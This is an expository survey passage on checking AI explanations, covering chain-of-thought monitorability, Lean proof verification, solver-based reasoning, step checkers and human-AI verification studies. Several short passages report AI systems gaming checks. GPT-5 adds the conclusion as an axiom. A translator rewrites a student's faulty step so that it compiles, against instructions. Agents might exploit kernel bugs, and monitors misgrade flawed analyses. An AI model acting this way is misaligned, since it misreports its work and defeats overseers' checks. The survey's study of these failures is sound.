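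A verifier can fail even when an explanation is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour monitorable by a given kind of monitor if that monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor's skill as well as the text. They argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa, and offer a case study for each direction.

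In the study of failed monitoring, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. Removing an internal signal linked to the step of identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step reflects something the model used. Three OpenAI models, given the code and a reference answer, then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human grade 42 percent of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched 53 percent. For example, they accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a text. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

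The converse case is less convincing. In a study by Li and colleagues, a monitor that had the correct answers perfectly distinguished 11 answers that a false expert endorsement had changed from 11 that it had not, while seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed. But they acknowledge that a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, so the study doesn't show that reasoning of unknown faithfulness helped anyone. The predict-then-explain results are better evidence that it can help, since those explanations could not have shaped the answers and still separated a group that was 93 percent accurate from one that was 14 percent accurate.

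## Checking the explanation by machine

A calibrator relies on a correlation between flawed explanations and wrong answers, and that correlation may not hold for another dataset or model. Logic gives a firmer guarantee, because an argument with true premises and valid steps has a true conclusion, wherever the argument came from. In the question about students, a model could pick "Mary" at random and then write down the two facts that support it. The answer would still be right, although the explanation would be unfaithful.

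Let Φ be the premises and a the answer. A verifier has to establish that Φ is true and that Φ ⊨ a, which means that a holds in every situation where Φ holds. Neither condition involves the model. Designers of proof software rely on the same separation, which LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* calls the de Bruijn criterion. The program that checks a proof is independent of whatever produced it, so faults in the producer cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

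A computer can check Φ ⊨ a reliably only if someone has written both Φ and a in a formal language. Even then, the guarantee fails if a premise is false, if the formal text means something different from the original, or if part of the reasoning is not given to the checker.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, formulated in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof came without a paper, as a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

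The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, though nobody could have read its 17 million lines in a day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four checks.

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
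3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Only the first check depends on human judgement about meaning, and experts had already made that judgement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof.

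Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because no proof of the statement could compile. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof would compile. A formal proof can also cover less than a reader assumes. Of 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

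The premises of a Lean proof are its axioms, and Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. The remaining risk was a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. AI agents had become good at finding such bugs, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* the worry that an agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has seen no agent try this unprompted.

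One response was a new checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche comes with a proof that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude for this. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs, so the Lean team added a translation of con-leche into another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to recur.

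Passing these checks is enough for a verifier. An interpreter learns much less from the code, which proves that the hypothesis is true but does not record what Claude tried or why it chose this route. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of check. Such a drastic rewrite leaves the proof just as certain, but it would destroy a record of how a model worked.

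The proof is also hard to learn from. Rubinstein wrote a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems, and its second version is 265 pages long. That version still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving them outright.

### A puzzle for a solver

Few questions come with a formal statement that experts have already examined. Usually the model has to write one. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, divide a reasoning problem into parsing the text, planning a solution and carrying out the plan. In a chain of thought the model does all three. In SatLM it only parses, writing the facts and the question as formulas with comments in between, and an automated solver does the rest. The solver returns an answer a if

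Φ̂ ⊨ (Q̂ = a)

where the hats mark the model's own version of the premises and the question.

In a small puzzle, Ana, Ben and Cara each give one talk, with one talk a day from Monday to Wednesday. Ana speaks before Ben. Cara does not speak on Tuesday. Cara speaks on Monday only if Ben speaks on Tuesday. Who speaks on Monday?

Let a, b and c be the days of the three talks, numbered 1 to 3. An accurate specification is

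a, b, c ∈ {1, 2, 3}, all different; a < b; c ≠ 2; c = 1 → b = 2

The first two clues leave the orders Ana–Ben–Cara and Cara–Ana–Ben. The last clue rules out the second order, because Cara has Monday but Ben does not have Tuesday, so the answer is Ana. The table shows what happens if the model gets one clue wrong. All four mistakes are of kinds listed in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026).

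| Translation | Orders that remain | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Ana–Ben–Cara | Ana |
| "Ana before Ben" becomes b < a | Ben–Ana–Cara, Cara–Ben–Ana | no single answer |
| "Only if" becomes "and" | none | contradiction |
| "Cara not on Tuesday" left out | Ana–Ben–Cara, Ana–Cara–Ben | Ana |
| "Only if" reversed: b = 2 → c = 1 | Cara–Ana–Ben | Cara |

The solver exposes two of the mistakes by failing to find an answer. Leaving out a clue does no harm here, because Ana speaks first in both remaining orders. Reversing the conditional gives a wrong answer to the original puzzle, even though every step of the solver's proof is valid. Ben cannot speak on Monday, since Ana precedes him. If he spoke on Tuesday, the reversed clue would put Cara on Monday, leaving no day for Ana before Ben. So Ben speaks on Wednesday. Cara cannot speak on Tuesday, so Cara speaks on Monday.

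Ye and colleagues measured how often the solver declined to answer and how often it answered wrongly. They used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. GSM is the set of GSM8K word problems, GSM-Sys is the subset that requires systems of equations, and CLUTRR asks how two members of a family are related. The last row shows a rival method in which the model writes a step-by-step program. All figures are percentages.

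| | GSM-Sys | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 69.4 | 71.8 | 68.3 |
| Wrong answer | 20.6 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| No answer | 10.0 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
| Right, when SatLM answered | 77.1 | 77.2 | 89.9 |
| Right, when the step-by-step program answered | 45.2 | 73.8 | 73.7 |

The solver makes no logical mistakes, so apart from any faulty reference answers, the wrong answers must come from the translation. On CLUTRR, SatLM returned no answer in about three quarters of the cases it didn't get right, compared with only a third on GSM-Sys. An incorrect equation often still has a solution, while an incorrect family tie is more likely to contradict the others.

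Using a solver for the reasoning still helped. When the model solved its own specifications in words instead, accuracy on GSM-Sys fell from 69.4 to 54.5 percent. In a sample of 40 problems that only the solver got right, drawn from GSM-Sys and two other datasets, the model's mistakes on the GSM-Sys problems were mostly in planning, not arithmetic.

Asking a model for several translations can catch some errors. *LINC*, a system described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), runs a solver on each translation and takes the most common answer. That should work for random errors, but if a model usually reads "only if" backwards, most of its translations will contain the same error and the vote won't catch it.

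### The sense in which these explanations are faithful

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used this arrangement both for accuracy and to ensure that the answer follows from the reasoning. They show an ordinary chain of thought that ends with the answer "0", a number that appears nowhere in the reasoning. In their method, a model breaks each question into smaller ones, written as comments, and answers them in code. An interpreter or other solver then runs the code to get the answer.

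With an ordinary chain of thought, the model can ignore its explanation z. Here the answer is

ŷ = S(z)

where S is the solver. The question can influence the answer only by way of the explanation, so nobody has to test for that dependence by cutting or corrupting the text. The code is a faithful account of how the system got from z to ŷ, whether or not the answer is right.

The guarantee does not cover how the model came to write z, a stage Lyu and colleagues call "still opaque". For example, if a prompt includes a professor's opinion in favour of one option, a model swayed by that opinion could write a program that arrives at that option without mentioning the professor. The cue test would count this as an omission even though the answer is computed from the program.

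The check does not cover the comments either, because the solver ignores them. Nothing forces them to match the code, so a user who cannot read code and relies on the comments is reading an unverified explanation. Leaving the comments out of the examples in the prompt made little difference to accuracy on three of four datasets.

*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition affects whether the answer is right, not whether the reasoning is faithful. In the puzzle, "Cara" follows from the reversed clue just as strictly as "Ana" follows from the accurate one.

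Execution also doesn't make the premises true, so a solver helps little when the hard part is knowing the facts. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies the densities of pears and water from memory, and the solver compares them. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, people judged only 66.7 percent of the reasoning chains behind right answers to be fully correct, compared with over 90 percent for school mathematics. One chain correctly concluded that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but from the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Accuracy with the solver was also lower than with an ordinary chain of thought on StrategyQA (63.0 against 72.5 percent), though it was higher on school word problems (72.3 against 63.3 percent).

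### Translations that repair mistakes

Work on formalisation often calls a translation "faithful" if it preserves the meaning of the text, which is different from being faithful to the model. Kim and colleagues tested whether newer models translate problems accurately or distort them to make a proof succeed. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to formalise and prove, in Lean, 303 logic problems written in English.

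When a model did everything in one pass, it rarely cheated. Told to prove a conclusion true, and in a separate run to prove it false, it mostly reported failure on whichever claim did not follow. When it could choose freely and committed to true or false, it was right 94 to 98 percent of the time. A model judge examined 124 proofs that disagreed with the dataset's label and found the translation accurate in 95 of them. A valid proof from an accurate translation cannot be wrong, so in those cases the label must be faulty, the English ambiguous, or the judge mistaken. Some problems were indeed faulty, including several with contradictory premises, from which anything follows.

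Splitting the task into two stages made matters worse. The model first settled on a translation, then had to prove the conclusion from it. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage, and in more than half of those runs the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals this immediately. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage, but it made its mistakes earlier, when there was no previous version to compare against. In one single-pass run, it turned a question about a design by Max into one about a design that Max adores, and the judge missed that too.

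A translation error is especially harmful if it hides a flaw in the reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean to give the students feedback. Experts found that it translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps inaccurately (about 2 percent), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19 percent). In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean rejected the step as written, and the system revised its translation until it compiled, which removed the mistake it should have reported. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when that was wrong.

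In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) produced the same effect deliberately. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. The Lean proof established the claim but did not test the argument the user wanted checked.

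Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler gap in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The written paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose accurately is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That argument concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often translation fails in practice, but the examples show that it does fail.

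How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to know. Someone who needs only the theorem can ignore the written argument, but checking whether a model's own chain of thought is sound requires a translation that keeps its mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that keeping the mistakes is not enough, because a translator could preserve the validity of each step but lose the rest of its content by turning every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1".

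### Checking a chain of thought in logic

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's reasoning in ordinary language and checks it afterwards, one step at a time. This lets it handle law and medicine, where arguments depend on facts that nobody has formalised.

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A solver checks whether the formula contradicts what has been established so far.
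3. If not, the solver checks whether the formula already follows.
4. If it does not follow, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tests whether they are consistent and sufficient.
5. The step goes on the list of established statements, or the system reports it as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable.

In one VeriCoT example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One reasoning step is that he is at most 18. This does not follow from his year of birth alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A later step uses the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, which VeriCoT finds in the source document. The reader gets a list of everything that must be true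 for the argument to work.

The example also shows how exact the logic has to be. A step saying that Charlie is at most 15 would be consistent with the added premise, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. Feng and colleagues say the step would contradict the premise, but it only fails to follow from it. The system would therefore look for another premise to support the step and should report it as ungrounded if it finds none. It would catch the error only if the language model does not invent a premise that fits.

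A second language model can judge the premises, but its judgments are not backed by proof. On tax law, it accepted 93.5 percent of the premises drawn from the source text and 83.9 percent of those drawn from common sense, so about one in six of the common-sense premises was doubtful.

The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic exercises (ProofWriter), questions about biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column is calculated from the other published figures.

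| Dataset | Chains that passed (%) | Right, all chains (%) | Right, if passed (%) | Right, if failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

On logic exercises, which come with explicit rules, passing VeriCoT's check is a strong sign that the answer is right. On biomedical questions, answers whose reasoning passed were right only about 4 percentage points more often than answers whose reasoning failed. VeriCoT could not verify most of the biomedical reasoning chains, usually because it found a step ungrounded, and most of those chains still led to right answers. It is too strict to test answers in such fields, although a person may find its list of premises useful.

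Without the search for premises, only 0.6 to 3.3 percent of chains passed, because people and models leave most of their premises unstated. Letting the model revise failed chains raised the share that passed on ProofWriter from 45.2 to 60.1 percent. However, the answers behind passing chains were then right slightly less often, 90.1 percent of the time, and overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Some revisions evidently made the reasoning easier to verify without making the answer right.

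*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that starts with a strict solver but loosens the logical constraints when the translation may be faulty or the problem has no single answer. This lets the system answer more problems, but answers reached with loosened constraints are not guaranteed to follow from the text.

### Learned step checkers

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a chain of thought. It doesn't use formal logic, and it can read any step that a person could. It is named for its use in providing rewards during training, but it can also serve as a verifier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which released a large set of step labels called PRM800K. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual scheme, which labels each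 step correct, neutral or incorrect.

After the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, it is unclear what it means for a later step to be "correct". If a chain miscalculates a length as 16 and then correctly doubles it to 32, the doubling is valid but the result is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole chain up to each step instead of the step alone, so every label from the first error onward is "incorrect". The task is then to find the first error. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a solution with T steps can be labeled in T + 1 ways, one for each step that could contain the first error and one for no error.

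Paying people to label steps is expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic substitute called Math-Shepherd, which stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it N times, and scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the score is 0.75. But this score measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is valid. A false step can score well because models often correct their own errors, as they did in many of the physics solutions discussed earlier. A valid step can also score badly if the rest of the problem is hard.

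In ProcessBench, the standard test, a checker reads solutions to mathematics problems and must identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). A checker that passes every solution therefore scores zero, because its accuracy on flawed solutions is zero. A checker that finds the first error in 60 percent of flawed solutions and passes 90 percent of sound ones scores 2 × 60 × 90 / (60 + 90) = 72.

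Human labels still matter on this test. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low. The paper's own method improved on ordinary supervised training by 9.2 percent, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a checker trained with far more step-level supervision, did best overall.

General language models can do the same job. On scientific and logical problems, *LSR-Ben* (2026) found that process reward models more often missed the first error, while general language models more often flagged a correct step before it.

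Small error rates add up over a long chain of steps. A checker that wrongly flags 1 percent of valid steps, independently of one another, would reject about 10 percent of sound ten-step solutions and 63 percent of sound hundred-step solutions. Reasoning models often write more than a hundred steps.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that accepting a bad step does more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time, and a checker accepts 90 percent of its right solutions and 10 percent of its wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the checker accepts 18 right and 8 wrong, so an accepted solution is right 69 percent of the time. Generating more solutions does not raise that figure. If the checker never accepted a wrong solution, it could reject half of the right ones and the only drawback would be the extra computing time needed to generate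 more. A proof checker is close to that ideal because it should never accept an invalid proof, though it rejects many sound arguments that nobody has formalised.

Some recent checkers generate a rationale for their verdicts. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a version that does this before its verdict on each step. A person can read the rationale and disagree with it, but it is another language model explanation, and no solver or kernel has checked it.

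## When people check the explanation

Solvers and proof checkers can only check what someone has formalised, so people still check most answers themselves. To verify an answer, a person needs an explanation that makes checking easier than working out the answer from scratch. Fok and Weld give two examples in which a system highlights text to explain its answer. In one, the system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, so the reader can verify the answer by reading the highlight. In the other, the system calls a film review positive and highlights some of its praise, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader can discover this only by reading the rest.

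The second highlight is plausible, so it could make a reader more confident in a wrong answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. People who agreed also caught fewer errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, perhaps because a missing step gives readers nothing to object to.

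### Accuracy alone and together

To find out whether explanations help, researchers compare the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone and the two together. They call it complementary performance when the pair is more accurate than either alone. They also measure over-reliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that the person accepts.

Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative, and each gets 80 right. The person then makes the final decision on 100 similar reviews with the model's help. At first the person sees only the model's answers and confidence, and later sees explanations as well.

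| | Answer and confidence | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Agreement with the model (%) | 82 | 90 |
| Over-reliance (%) | 40 | 60 |
| Joint accuracy (%) | 86 | 86 |

With explanations, the person accepts four more right answers and four more wrong ones, so joint accuracy stays the same. In general, for questions with two possible answers,

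joint accuracy = m · r + (1 − m) · (1 − w)

where m is the model's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and w the over-reliance. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, the same changes in r and w would raise joint accuracy from about 91 to 95 percent. The explanations would look like a success, but the model alone would do at least as well.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person who catches a model's mistake still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell when a model is wrong, using a model that is right 10 percent of the time. Alone, one is 80 percent accurate and the other 50 percent. With the model they reach only 82 and 55 percent, because they must still answer the other 90 percent of questions themselves.

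Measuring over-reliance can also overstate the harm, because the person might have made the same mistake without help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions on difficult questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but they were no less accurate on those questions than people without help. Fok and Weld argue that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time should usually defer to a model that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even though this will occasionally mean accepting an error. They therefore prefer to measure success by joint accuracy.

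### More agreement without more accuracy

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time and people working with the model 74.6 percent, but the model alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so using its answers directly would have improved accuracy more.

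Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and models were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the model's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, based partly on a test preparation book. A bonus for scoring above 90 percent on the reviews discouraged participants from copying the model, which was right 84 percent of the time.

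On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82 percent accurate. Their accuracy rose to 89 percent when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and to 88 percent when they also saw highlights for that answer. On all three tasks, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy over showing just the model's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

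The book reviews were an exception, with highlights raising accuracy by 5 percent on the reviews the model got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the model less.

They also tried showing arguments for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but joint accuracy did not improve significantly. When a person instead of LIME chose the highlights for the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants called the model's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, so users' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how accurate their decisions are.

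### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld's theory accounts for these results. Most explanations describe what influenced the model, but the reader can't tell from that whether its answer is right. A model can be wrong for a credible reason, as with the film review, or right for a bad reason, which may lead the reader to reject a correct answer. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem, so the explanation saves no work.

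They list 29 experiments from earlier papers and classify 24 as using explanations that did not allow verification. In 21 of these, the person and model together did not achieve complementary performance, which means outperforming both the person alone and the model alone. In the other three, they achieved it even without explanations. They also achieved it in all five experiments where explanations did allow verification. Those five covered trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people discussed with a model.

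The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were published, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they count the arguments for the law school questions as not allowing verification, although a careful reader could check at least part of the logic.

They propose a better test, which fixes the classification in advance. A system says which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Showing the reader only the path to that exit should not help, because another exit might be nearer, but showing the shortest path to each exit should help, because the reader can compare them.

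### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

In *Show me the evidence*, part of Sun's thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the model's verdict and certainty and could open two documents the model had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read about the agreements and conflicts in the evidence that made the model more or less certain. The third group got no explanation, only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

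In a pilot, people who were asked whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the model. In the main study, the researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research, with five minutes per claim.

| Verdicts accepted (%) | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 72.8 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
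| When the model was wrong | 35.5 | 39.5 | 32.1 |

People who saw an explanation of the verdict accepted both right and wrong answers slightly more often, the pattern that Bansal and colleagues had found, but the differences between groups could easily be chance. Participants said they relied on the evidence in 67.8 percent of decisions, and 64 percent of them opened both documents for every claim. Explanations partly replaced this reading, since 83 percent of people without one opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one.

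This fits the theory, because the explanations added little to what was already in the documents. However, everyone had access to the documents, so the study cannot show how much the documents helped. It also cannot measure joint accuracy, because "do more research" is not a verdict on the claim.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a more direct test in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They varied what people saw while judging whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. A second model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgement. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the second model had low confidence and was right only about 60 percent of the time.

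Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided raters when the model's hidden judgement was right (79.3 percent against 71.3) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0 percent against 61.5). Adding the model's reasoning and judgements raised accuracy to 86 percent when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, this additional help did not improve accuracy significantly.

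This supports Fok and Weld, because quotations let raters check the sentence, whereas the model's reasoning mostly gives them grounds to accept its judgement. However, raters who saw only evidence had no judgement to defer to, so withholding the model's judgement may explain part of the benefit. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that beat no help overall (p = 0.023), which is modest support after nine comparisons.

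In a further round, the team used the model's judgement where its confidence was high. For the remaining sentences, it used a majority vote of people who were given evidence. This combination was right on 91.3 percent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7 percent for the model alone and 89.3 percent for the combination when the people were unaided. But the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and raters were improving with practice, which may explain part of the two-point difference between the combinations with aided and unaided people.

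By the final round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer significantly helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest version of the model's output made them less accurate. Making an answer easier to verify therefore helps only if people can't already check it well on their own.

Evidence also has to be easy to reach. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues report that people in that study clicked a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and suggest that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their contents.

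### Making the reasoning easier to check

When an answer comes from a calculation, there may be no document to consult, so the reader has to check the steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to school word problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three presented the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram linking the quantities, each with a summary of the problem alongside. Each student judged ten solutions and tried to locate any error.

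| Format | Judged correctly (%) | Wrong step found (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant, but the pairwise differences in time were not. The accuracy gains are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, more than any group achieved, so a format could raise the score just by making students more suspicious. A student could not identify the wrong step through suspicion alone, so the second column is better evidence. Every group had an explanation, so the study compares formats and cannot show whether seeing the reasoning helped at all.

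*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) mixed sound and flawed reasoning more evenly and got a less favourable result for structure. Fifty people read solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. With an ordinary chain of thought, they found the planted error 95.5 percent of the time and saw errors in 7.7 percent of sound solutions. With a format that states a plan and then carries it out, they found the planted error only 57.1 percent of the time and saw errors in 19.2 percent of sound solutions. Yet 26 percent chose this format as their overall favourite, compared with 22 percent for the chain of thought.

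The samples are small, and each person looked for errors in only one problem, so the false-alarm rates probably reflect two mistakes in one format and five in the other. Zhou and colleagues also rearranged the same reasoning on the screen, while Lim and colleagues prompted the model to reason differently for each format. Better layout may therefore help even if planning and decomposition do not.

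We can't conclude much about reasoning models from either result, because the solutions in both studies had only a few steps. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought harder to interpret and more demanding than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of them. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lost track when a chain contained corrections or branches, and some relied on a web search or their own knowledge instead. A summary may therefore be easier to verify than the full chain, although it leaves out some of what the model wrote before answering.

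### This answer and the next one

Zhou and Lim's participants checked reasoning that researchers had inserted errors into, so the flawed explanations did not faithfully describe how any model had reached its answer. People could still find the errors because they only had to compare each step with the problem and the earlier steps. Fok and Weld make the same point about people, who often solve a problem by intuition and then justify the answer with reasoning that others can check.

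Faithfulness matters when the person draws a conclusion about the model. If a model picks "Mary" by counting names but cites the right facts, a reader can safely accept that answer. But a reader who concludes that the model can be trusted to combine facts, and stops checking, will miss the errors it makes by counting names. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less and the explanations more, though both correlations were weak. Some participants also trusted the system less when its explanation got the evidence wrong. That inference is sound only if the same mistake contributed to the verdict.

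People can also decide when to trust a model without any explanation, by using its past accuracy or a reliable confidence score. Jain and colleagues chose which sentences to give to people this way. But accuracy on familiar questions is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and a faithful explanation could help there. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. If the highlight is faithful, a doctor has reason to distrust the system on future scans even if this diagnosis is right, but an unfaithful highlight may lead the doctor to abandon a good system. So far there is little evidence that people can learn when to trust a model from its own explanations, which barely helped Hong and Roth's participants predict GPT-4's answers.

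## Teaching with explanations in the prompt

The learner can also be a language model, with a few solved examples in its prompt as the lesson. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, Brown and colleagues introduced this kind of in-context learning in 2020. With the question about students as the only example, a prompt might look like this:

> Mary hangs out with Danielle. Kevin is a student. James hangs out with Thomas. Christopher agrees with Kevin. Danielle is a student. Thomas is a plumber. Tiffany agrees with Matthew. Matthew is a plumber. Who hangs out with a student? Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. The answer is Mary.
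>
> Laura thanks Peter. Ruth is a farmer. Oscar avoids Helen. Peter is a nurse. Simon thanks Ruth. Helen is a farmer. Karen avoids Paul. Paul is a nurse. Who avoids a farmer?

A model that follows the pattern will write that Helen is a farmer and Oscar avoids Helen, and then answer "Oscar". Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, define the model's answer as

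â = arg maxₐ Σₑ p(a, e | q, C), with C = (q₁, e₁, a₁), …, (qₘ, eₘ, aₘ)

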